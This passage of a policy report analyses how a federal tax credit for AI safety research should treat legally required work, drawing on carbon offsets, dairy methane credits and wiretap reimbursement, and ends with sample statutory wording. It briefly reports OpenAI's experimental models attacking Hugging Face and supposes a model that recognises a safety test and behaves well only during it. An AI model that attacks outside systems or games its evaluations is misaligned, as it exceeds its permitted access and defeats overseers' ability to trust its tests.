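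The careful developer might support the bill anyway, because it would take away its rival's $15 million advantage. $5 million is also small compared with the other things at stake in AI legislation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in 2026 and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. A company that worries its rivals won't slow down when it does may value a law that binds all of them far more than a tax credit.

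Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would face this conflict between its own proposals. It proposed the 25% credit, but it also wants stricter laws. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency alone isn't enough. If Congress adopted the credit with an exclusion for legally required work and later passed the stricter law, companies could lose the credit for safety research that the law required.

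State regulators raised a similar worry about FERC's cybersecurity incentive, which ends when a standard becomes mandatory. Climate policy offers two longer-running examples.

#### Carbon offsets and climate laws

The Clean Development Mechanism, created under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, let rich countries meet part of their climate targets by paying for emission cuts in developing ones. A project earned credits for the difference between its emissions and a baseline, the emissions that would have occurred without the project.

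If a landfill releases methane equivalent to 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, a project that captures all of it earns 100,000 credits a year, worth $1 million at $10 each. If the country then requires landfills to capture their methane, the baseline falls to zero and the project stops earning credits. A good climate law would therefore cost the country $1 million a year in foreign money.

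The CDM's Executive Board tried to remove this incentive. Its *Clarifications on the Consideration of National and/or Sectoral Policies and Circumstances* let projects ignore policies that favoured cleaner technology if governments had introduced them since November 11, 2001. The landfill could therefore keep earning credits as if the new law didn't exist. Older policies still counted, presumably because governments had adopted them before the mechanism's rules could influence them.

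The board also had to stop governments from raising their baselines. If a country had introduced a policy favouring dirtier technology after December 11, 1997, projects had to calculate their baselines without it. Otherwise, a government could have encouraged coal and then sold the emission reductions from replacing it. A developer might try something similar by cutting back its framework shortly before a safety research credit began, so that more of its existing work counted as voluntary.

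The board's solution gave up some additionality, because a project could sell credits for cuts that the law would have produced anyway. The buyer could then use those credits to justify real emissions elsewhere. An AI safety credit that didn't account for new laws would similarly pay for tests the law required, though it wouldn't give anyone permission to build a more dangerous model.

It was also hard to apply. A later working paper, the CDM Executive Board's *The Application of E+/E- Policies in the Assessment of Additionality*, explains that officials can often calculate the size of a direct subsidy and leave it out. A mandatory energy standard for new buildings has no subsidy to leave out, and it can change the cost of ordinary buildings so much that nobody can tell what a project added. After ten years of compulsory AI testing, it would be just as hard to know which tests developers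 would have run voluntarily.

The worry about governments came up in practice in late 2009, when the board rejected several Chinese wind farms amid suspicions that China had lowered its guaranteed prices for wind power to keep such projects eligible. China disputed this.

In the offset market, the government that passed the law also lost the foreign money. AI developers can't pass laws, so a credit would influence laws only through their lobbying. But a federal credit would put California in much the same position as the developing country. If its legislators required the $5 million test, each California company that already ran it would lose $1.25 million of federal money per model.

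#### Methane from dairy farms

California's Low Carbon Fuel Standard makes companies that sell high-carbon fuel buy credits from companies that sell cleaner fuel. Dairy farm projects earn some of those credits by capturing methane from manure in a covered pond or tank, called a digester, and turning it into vehicle fuel.

These projects earn unusually many credits because the state assumes the methane would otherwise have escaped. Fuel made from landfill gas doesn't get this bonus because landfills generally have to capture their gas already. Suppose the standard for the year is 80 grams of carbon dioxide per megajoule. Dairy fuel that scores −300 with the bonus would earn credits for 380 grams. If it scored 50 without the bonus, it would earn credits for only 30 grams, so a requirement to capture methane could eliminate over 90% of the project's credits.

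California's legislature anticipated the problem. SB 1383, a 2016 law, required the state's air regulator to reduce methane from livestock manure by up to 40% from 2013 levels by 2030. It also barred any regulations from taking effect before 2024 and guaranteed at least ten years of credits to projects developed before then. Under the fuel programme's rules, if capture becomes compulsory, a project normally keeps its credits until the end of its current ten-year period but can't start another.

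A digester that began earning credits in 2020 would therefore keep them until 2030 even if a mandate arrived in 2027. This protects early investors and gives other farmers a reason to build before the mandate. But the owner of the 2020 digester would lose any chance of renewal, and a farmer without a digester would have to build one without earning credits. Both would have a financial reason to oppose the mandate.

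When the regulator revised the fuel programme in November 2024, it already had the power to regulate manure methane but still hadn't required capture. The credits may have contributed to the delay, but they can't fully explain it. SB 1383 also requires any regulation to be feasible and cost-effective, and legislators worried that strict rules would push dairies into other states.

The dairy credits are probably a better guide to small AI companies than to OpenAI or Google. A digester may depend on its credits to stay in business, so its owner has a strong reason to lobby for them. A few million dollars would matter little to a frontier developer. The exclusion would therefore probably affect frontier developers' frameworks, which they can easily reword, more than their positions on major laws.

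### Paying for consent

On the other hand, helping pay for required work could make strict laws easier to pass. If the Treasury covers a quarter of the cost, companies may oppose a mandate less strongly, and regulators may feel able to require more.

The 1994 Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act is the best American example. In the early 1990s, the FBI feared that new digital telephone networks would make wiretaps impossible. No member of Congress sponsored its 1992 proposal to make telephone companies build in access for investigators. The 1994 Act imposed that duty but also authorised $500 million to reimburse the companies for modifying equipment installed by January 1, 1995. The companies generally had to pay for newer equipment themselves.

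The $500 million probably helped, since the carriers had objected partly to the cost. But Congress also left internet services out of the law and let the industry write the technical standards, so we can't tell how much of the carriers' consent was due to the money.

The reimbursement also weakened the duty. If a carrier asked for payment for its old equipment and the government didn't agree to pay, that equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or significantly upgraded it. A tax credit wouldn't have quite this problem, because companies could claim it without waiting for Congress to set aside money each year. But if Congress later let the credit expire, companies could argue that the duty should end too.

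Congress also limited the wiretap payments mostly to equipment that predated the law. The AI equivalent would be to help developers pay to test models they had released before testing became mandatory. A permanent credit for testing every future model would be much more generous.

The leading AI developers may not need a tax credit to support safety rules. Anthropic supported SB 53. OpenAI opposed California's earlier bill and didn't support SB 53 until after the governor signed it, but The Next Web reports that the company has since backed stronger laws in New York and Illinois. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as combining audits, incident reports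 and risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size. No tax credit was on offer when OpenAI took these positions.

Other companies do resist safety requirements. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that New York dropped an audit requirement after negotiations heavily influenced by industry, and that Illinois faced fierce lobbying from technology companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI. A tax credit might soften some of this opposition. But many of the complaints about SB 53 in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis concerned trade secrets, whistleblower rules and the size of penalties, which a credit would not fix.

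Still, a credit could be a good deal if it saved an important requirement, such as the independent audits that California's legislators dropped from SB 53. If ten developers had each paid $2 million a year for an audit, a 25% credit would have cost $5 million a year in total. That would have been a low price for keeping the audits, provided that opponents accepted them in return. California would have had to offer the credit during negotiations, because companies that already have a credit have no reason to concede anything for it.

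A federal credit would complicate such a bargain. California could require expensive tests and leave the US Treasury to pay a quarter of the bill. This might encourage state legislators to demand more safety work, but it would also give them less reason to check whether the work was worth its full cost.

### Laws that match existing practice

Paying for required work also creates the opposite risk, that companies will lobby for laws requiring what they already do. They gain from this only if the law makes a practice newly eligible for the credit. If the credit already covers a test as voluntary research, making the test compulsory earns the developer nothing extra. But audits, record-keeping and routine monitoring might not count as research. If a developer already spent $8 million a year on them and a new law made them eligible as required work, the developer would receive $2 million a year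 without doing anything differently.

OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 shows how this could happen. After its experimental models attacked Hugging Face, the company asked California in August 2026 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI was already strengthening its own security, at what it called "great cost". If California adopted the amendments and legally required work earned a 25% credit, the Treasury would pay for part of that security work.

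OpenAI had other reasons to ask for stricter rules. It wanted to show that it took the attack seriously, and the rules could hurt its competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could create a "moat" around established developers, though he thought the protections might be necessary. A credit would slightly reduce that advantage by lowering costs for profitable rivals.

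The request addressed a real gap, since the attack hadn't triggered SB 53's disclosure rules. The monitoring was also expensive, so the request doesn't look like an attempt to get paid for existing practices. But OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack and would leave out many other ways a model could misbehave during training. Companies know most about the safeguards they have already built, so even well-meaning ones are likely to propose laws around those safeguards.

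Anthropic's draft federal bill gives more cause for concern. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) says the company had been showing the bill to members of Congress. The bill would require outside evaluators, which Anthropic already uses. But *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that the evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would set standards for them. Anthropic's bill would also override state laws on frontier AI without letting the Commerce Department set its own standards for evaluators or safe models.

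The draft does more than describe Anthropic's practices. Hashim considers its provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act. He attributes the draft's weaknesses to Anthropic's fear of the government's power over the company. Anthropic has promised to revise the section on state laws. It can't have written the bill to collect a credit, because none is available.

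A credit would make a weak audit rule more attractive to developers. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warns that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. A developer that paid $200,000 for such an audit would meet its legal duty and get $50,000 back from the Treasury, whether or not the auditor had looked hard enough to find problems.

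## What eligibility rules could a legislature write?

A legislature could credit all safety work or exclude everything the law requires, but both rules have serious flaws. Crediting only the cost of going beyond the legal minimum looks more workable, as does crediting the development of new safety tests, whether or not a law prompted it. Almost any rule would need a way to sort costs that serve several purposes.

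### One test, several purposes

Suppose a developer spends $1.6 million testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. EU law requires this kind of test, the developer's managers will use the results to decide whether to release the model, and its researchers will publish a paper about them. The company could honestly describe the whole cost as compliance, product development or research.

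A tax auditor should work out what the developer would have had to spend just to comply with the law, rather than ask for the work's main purpose, because developers would usually give whichever answer earned the credit. Suppose a developer spends $1.6 million on testing when a $1 million test would have satisfied the EU's AI Office. The other $600,000 went beyond the law. If $200,000 of that paid for checking how well the model answers ordinary biology questions, the auditor should remove it too, because it is product work that will help sell the model to drug companies. A 25 percent credit would then apply to $400,000 and be worth $100,000.

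To check this, the auditor would need a test plan written before the work began. The plan would have to describe the version needed for compliance and each addition to it. Invoices, computing logs and staff time records would show what the additions cost.

Large developers will soon have to keep some of these records anyway. For general research credit claims, the IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025) require a breakdown by "business component" for tax years beginning after 2025. A business component is a product, process, piece of software or similar thing that the company is developing or improving. In Europe, developers that signed the Code of Practice must keep safety records for at least ten years, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald,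 Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also requires them to log how and why they changed their safety framework. That log could show whether a developer dropped a test from its framework shortly before claiming a credit for it.

Salaries are harder than invoices to divide between voluntary and required work. Bloomberg Government's *Can Soaring Tech Salaries Still Qualify for R&D Tax Credits?* warns that examiners look at what a highly paid AI scientist did, regardless of job title, and want evidence from when the work was done. Suppose a researcher earns $2 million and spends half the year on voluntary research, 30% on required tests and the rest on recruiting. With a 25% credit, the company could claim $250,000. If it overstated the voluntary share by ten percentage points, it would gain another $50,000, and an auditor would struggle to prove the overstatement without time records.

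#### Existing rules for mixed costs

The general research credit already has rules for mixed costs, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*. If at least 80% of a company's research on a product is experimentation, the rest can qualify too. A similar rule for safety research would tempt developers to bundle required work with voluntary work. A developer could add an $8 million required test to a $32 million voluntary project, claim the whole as one project that was 80% voluntary, and collect an extra $2 million in tax credit.

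The existing regulation limits this trick because the remaining 20% can't include excluded activities, such as routine quality checks. Congress should put required work on the equivalent list of exclusions for a safety research credit.

If a product fails the 80% test as a whole, the company applies the test to smaller and smaller parts of it. In the regulation's example, a motorcycle engine doesn't qualify, but the new carburettor in it may. Similarly, a $100 million safety programme that was 40% required work would fail as a whole, but the developer could still claim for the voluntary projects within it.

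Some costs can't be split. For software that serves both a company's own administration and outsiders such as customers, the regulation lets the company count 25% of the cost if it expects outsiders to account for at least 10% of the use. The same rule would overpay a developer whose safety test went only slightly beyond the law. If 12% of the test's cost was voluntary, the developer could keep vague records, count 25%, and more than double its credit. Counting only 10% would be safer because it would remove the incentive to keep vague records.

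### Work required abroad

Article 55 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires tests that SB 53 doesn't directly require. If Congress excluded only work that American law requires, taxpayers would help pay for tests that developers already have to run for Europe. Suppose a developer spends $40 million a year on required work, and $25 million of that is required only by the EU. A 25% credit on the $25 million would cost $6.25 million a year without adding any safety work, since the developer will obey EU law anyway.

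FERC's cybersecurity rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cybersecurity Investment Provisions* (2023), excludes spending mandated by local, state or federal law, as well as anything "otherwise legally mandated". It's unclear whether that phrase covers foreign law. This hardly matters for an American electricity company, but a legislature writing an AI credit would need to settle it.

Excluding work that foreign law requires would slightly penalise exporting. Suppose two American developers run the same $1 million test, and only one sells in Europe, where the law requires the test. That developer gets no credit, while the other gets $250,000. No large developer would give up the European market over this, though.

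A developer might run a safety test in March, release the model in America in April and release it in Europe in September. The test wouldn't be legally necessary for the American release, but the EU's Code of Practice lets developers reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate, so the test could help the developer meet EU requirements. Congress could treat a foreign requirement as binding if the developer offers the model where the requirement applies within 12 months of the test, and require the developer to repay any credit already claimed for the test. An auditor would need the model's release date in each country and the risk report that the developer sent to the EU's AI Office.

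### Work that changes status

Voluntary work can later become required, as in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Suppose an audit costs $2 million. If the credit covers only voluntary audits, a large developer would get $500,000 for one in November 2027 and nothing for one in February 2028.

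A tax auditor should use the date of the work, rather than the date of payment, to decide whether the law required it. Otherwise, a developer could claim the credit for audits that the law requires in 2028 and 2029 by paying for them in December 2027. The safety auditor's contract and time sheets would show when the work took place, and the developer's revenue figures would show when the developer became large enough for the duty to apply.

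FERC's rule treats a government directive as a mandate, even if it isn't a law. If the tax credit used similar wording, the White House's December 31 deadline for hiring safety auditors might already make the 2027 audit count as required.

Required work can also become voluntary. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years. If only state law had required $15 million of a developer's work, that work would become voluntary and could earn a credit of $3.75 million a year, even if the developer changed nothing. The credit would be easier to justify than before, though, because the developer would be free to stop the work. The auditor could apply the law in force on the day the developer did the work.

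### The flaw in previous-year tests

Comparing a developer's spending with last year's doesn't separate required work from voluntary research. Suppose spending rises from $60 million to $100 million only because a new law requires $40 million of work. A 25% incremental credit would pay the developer $10 million for work it had to do anyway.

If the credit instead covered all spending once the total exceeded the previous year's, as in Haykel's Matrix example, the same developer would collect $25 million. The next year, it would get nothing if it spent $100 million again, but another $25 million if it spent one dollar more. Developers would have a strong incentive to move invoices from one year to the next.

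A previous-year test can also deny credit for extra research. Suppose a law lapses and a developer's required work falls from $40 million to $20 million, while its voluntary research rises from $60 million to $70 million. Its total spending falls from $100 million to $90 million, so it gets no credit for the additional $10 million of voluntary research.

To measure growth in voluntary research consistently, a legislature could apply the same legal requirements to both years. Suppose a developer voluntarily spent $100 million on research last year, including $40 million on tests that a new law now requires. This year it adds $10 million of new research. If the tests count last year but not this year, its voluntary spending appears to fall from $100 million to $70 million. If the tests count in neither year, its voluntary spending rises from $60 million to $70 million, and an incremental credit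 pays $2.5 million.

Last year's spending is a poor base for an incremental credit. An extra $1 million of research earns the developer $250,000 this year, but it also raises next year's base by $1 million, which reduces that year's credit by the same amount. At a 10% interest rate, receiving the $250,000 a year before losing it is worth only about $23,000. A fixed base, such as average voluntary spending in the three years before the credit began, would avoid this problem, although it would become outdated as the company grew.

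### Seven rules compared

The table applies seven rules to the developer from earlier sections, which spends $40 million a year on required work and $60 million on voluntary research. A 25% credit leads it to spend $15 million more on voluntary research. The last column shows what it would gain by leaving a planned $5 million test out of its SB 53 framework, if no other law requires the test.

| Rule | Public cost | Extra research | Extra research per public dollar | Gain from leaving out the test |
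| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit everything | $28.75 million | $15 million | $0.52 | $0 |
| Exclude all required work | $18.75 million | $15 million | $0.80 | $1.25 million |
| Credit the part above the legal minimum | $19.25 million | $17 million | $0.88 | $1.25 million |
| Credit early compliance until the duty applies | $18.75 million | $15 million | $0.80 | $1.25 million |
| Credit required work at half rate | $23.75 million | $15 million | $0.63 | $625,000 |
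| Credit required work only for small firms | $18.75 million | $15 million | $0.80 | $1.25 million |
| Credit new test methods, but not routine tests or reports | $21.25 million | $15 million | $0.71 | $0 |

The third row assumes the credit also leads the developer to spend $2 million on improving its required tests. The fourth covers a year in which all the duties already apply, and the sixth assumes the developer is too large for the relief. The last row assumes that $10 million of the spending on required work goes to developing new methods, and that the developer would have spent it anyway.

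#### Crediting or excluding everything

Crediting all safety work, required or not, is the easiest rule to administer. Auditors would still have to separate safety work from product work, but they wouldn't need to know what the EU or Illinois required. Developers could make firm promises without losing money and would have no tax reason to oppose new laws. But this developer would receive $10 million a year for work it has to do anyway, and the cost would grow whenever another legislature required more. If a new state law doubled required work to $80 million, the Treasury would owe another $10 million without Congress voting on it.

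Excluding required work saves that money, but it means separating required work from voluntary work, with all the difficulties that involves. It also rewards developers for writing thin frameworks and gives careful developers a reason to oppose laws that would require what they already do. If the exclusion covers any test that a law requires, it removes the credit's incentive to improve the test. A developer considering a $1.6 million version of a $1 million weapons test would get no credit for the extra $600,000.

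#### Paying above the legal minimum

Crediting only the extra $600,000 restores that incentive and gives the best return in the table. It's also the hardest rule to administer, because someone has to decide what the minimum is.

EU law makes this especially difficult. The Code of Practice says that appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art", so the minimum rises as methods improve, and a test that exceeds it this year may be required next year. The requirements for outside evaluation are also unclear. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that signatories must give evaluators adequate access, which can include a model's internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*,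 point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. If a developer spends $300,000 to give evaluators deeper access, nobody can say with confidence how much of that was required.

The developer could estimate the minimum and have an executive sign the estimate, but it would benefit from a low figure. Putting the minimum for the weapons test at $700,000 instead of $1 million would gain it $75,000. A regulator could instead publish a standard cost for each common test. This would be simpler, but a developer that wasted an extra $600,000 on a $1 million test would appear to have done more safety work than the law required. The auditor would still have to check what the extra money had bought, such as more specialists or more time with the model.

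#### Early compliance

A legislature could exclude legally required work from the credit either from the date it adopts the requirement or from the date the requirement takes effect. If it chooses the later date, work done to comply early would still qualify.

Suppose a developer already does $60 million of voluntary research, and a law will require another $40 million of testing a year from now. If the credit persuades the developer to start the tests now, the Treasury pays $28.75 million and gets $55 million of extra work, or $1.91 for each dollar of credit. If the developer was going to start now anyway, the Treasury gets $0.52 of extra work per dollar. The credit seems unlikely to bring forward such expensive tests, because the developer would have to think that having the results a year early was worth at least $30 million.

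One-off purchases are more promising. Suppose a small maker of hiring software needs a €200,000 system for keeping legally required logs. Leaving aside running costs, buying it a year early costs the company about €18,000 at a 10% interest rate. A 10% credit, worth €20,000, should therefore be enough. A 25% credit would pay €50,000, nearly three times what is needed.

Early credits could also help auditors prepare. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version of SB 53, legislators delayed compulsory audits until 2030 to give a young industry time to grow. If ten developers each bought a $2 million audit in 2027, auditors would get $20 million of business before the Illinois deadline, at a public cost of $5 million. But some developers already hire outside evaluators and would collect the credit without doing anything new. FERC deals with this problem by making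 a company attest that it hadn't already been paying for materially the same thing for more than three months before FERC's approval of the new standard took effect.

An auditor can check early compliance fairly easily, mainly by looking at dates. But once the duty applies, excluding required work from the credit rewards companies for writing thin frameworks as much as before.

#### Half rates and small firms

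Crediting required work at half the normal rate is a compromise that has some of the faults of both full credit and exclusion. The developer gets 12.5% of its $40 million, so the Treasury still pays $5 million a year for no extra research. Auditors have to sort costs as carefully as they would under an exclusion, although each mistake involves half as much money. The half rate also halves the reward for thin frameworks. It might soften opposition to a new law, and if a legislature had to pay for industry's support, this could cost less than crediting everything.

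A legislature could answer the objection about compliance burdens by limiting the relief to small firms. If 1,000 small European providers each spent €200,000 on required work, a refundable 25% credit would cost €50 million. The credit would lead to little additional research, but it might keep some useful products on the market.

The revenue threshold in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) wouldn't work, because companies below it have few duties to comply with. The IRS already excuses companies from detailed reporting if they have no more than $50 million in gross receipts and claim for no more than $1.5 million of research, and those figures would be a better starting point. Congress should also count the revenue of affiliated companies, as SB 53 does. Otherwise, a large developer could qualify by moving its required testing into a small subsidiary. Large developers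 would still have the same incentive to write thin frameworks as under a full exclusion.

#### New test methods

Under the last rule, eligibility would depend on the kind of work the developer did, whether or not a law required it. The general research credit already works this way. In one of the regulation's examples, a carmaker redesigns a car's hood to meet government fuel economy rules. The engineers don't know in advance how to lower the hood without overheating the engine, so they design and test several versions. The work qualifies even though its purpose is to meet a legal requirement.

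This approach avoids most of the earlier problems, because an auditor wouldn't need to know whether the EU required a test, when a duty began or what a developer had promised. The Code of Practice makes a similar distinction. It treats using the state of the art as part of compliance and separately encourages developers to advance it.

Taxpayers would still pay for some research that a legal duty prompted. In the table, they pay $2.5 million toward the $10 million that the developer already spends on new methods. But a law rarely fixes how much a company must spend on inventing a test, so the credit may lead the company to spend more. If spending on new methods responded to the credit as strongly as voluntary research does, it would rise by $2.5 million and the return would be $0.80, the same as under a full exclusion.

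A rule that credits only new work is weak mainly because new work is hard to separate from routine work. Developers would describe repeat runs of a test as experiments. The rule also wouldn't help fund a known test that needs more money, such as a bioweapons test with too few biologists, whereas the above-minimum rule would.

### Sample wording

The above-minimum rule needs a clear definition of required work. It could read:

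A legislature could bar a developer from claiming the credit for work that a law, regulation, government directive, court order or legal settlement requires it to do. The bar would cover a requirement in another country if the developer offers the model there within 12 months of the work. A requirement would count from the day it applies to the developer. A promise that the developer chose to make in its own safety framework would not count as a requirement, unless a law would require the same work without the promise. A developer that does more than a requirement demands could claim the additional cost. If it cannot separate that cost, and at least 10% of the total clearly went beyond the requirement, it could claim 10% of the total. If the credit depends on an earlier year's spending, the developer would have to calculate both years' spending under the requirements that apply in the later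 year.

Paragraph (4) removes the tax incentive to write a thin framework. A developer that promised the $5 million test in its SB 53 framework would get the same $1.25 million credit as one that left the test out, so the gain in the table falls to zero. Taxpayers would help pay for some work that SB 53 requires, but that seems acceptable because the developer chose the duty and could have avoided it by promising less. Article 55 would still exclude most ordinary weapons tests, whatever the framework contains.

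Under the settlement clause, if California's lawsuit against OpenAI ended with an agreement to monitor models more closely, OpenAI couldn't claim a tax credit worth a quarter of the monitoring cost. A careful developer would still have a reason to oppose new laws, since a statute requiring tests it already runs would end its credit for them.

The rule for new methods could be shorter:

> (1) A developer may claim the credit for experiments to create or validate a new method of measuring or reducing a serious risk from AI, even if a law requires it to assess or reduce that risk. (2) A method is new if, when the experiments began, an expert could not have told from existing knowledge whether it would work. (3) The developer may not claim for running an established test, for repeating a new test after validating it, or for preparing a report that a law requires. (4) The developer must publish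 the method within 12 months, but may withhold details that would endanger the public.

Paragraph (2) is deliberately stricter than the general research credit, which a company can claim without learning anything new to skilled professionals. It is closer to the Australian definition in AustLII. But the sample omits Australia's exclusion for legal compliance, which is broad enough to disqualify a new test that a developer invented to satisfy Article 55.

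The general credit's definition would also be too narrow because it mostly excludes research done after a product is ready for sale, and researchers often discover how a model misbehaves only after its release. The sample covers research on released models as well.

Suppose a developer spends $3 million inventing a test for loss of control, then $500,000 running it on each new model. The developer would earn a credit of $750,000 for the invention and nothing for the later runs. If a new model learned to recognise the test and behave well only while taking it, the developer would have to redesign the test, and the redesign would qualify. An auditor would want to see the question the experiments were meant to answer, the date the developer decided the test worked, and the published method.

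Under either rule, the Treasury could settle many claims in advance by publishing a list of eligible AI safety work, with help from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that develops technical standards. FERC keeps a similar list of cybersecurity investments that it presumes eligible unless someone shows otherwise, and companies that receive the incentive must report each year on what they bought. Research into how models reach their answers would be an easy first entry on the Treasury's list. Outside audits would be harder to list under the first rule, because the Treasury would have to remove them as soon as the law required them.
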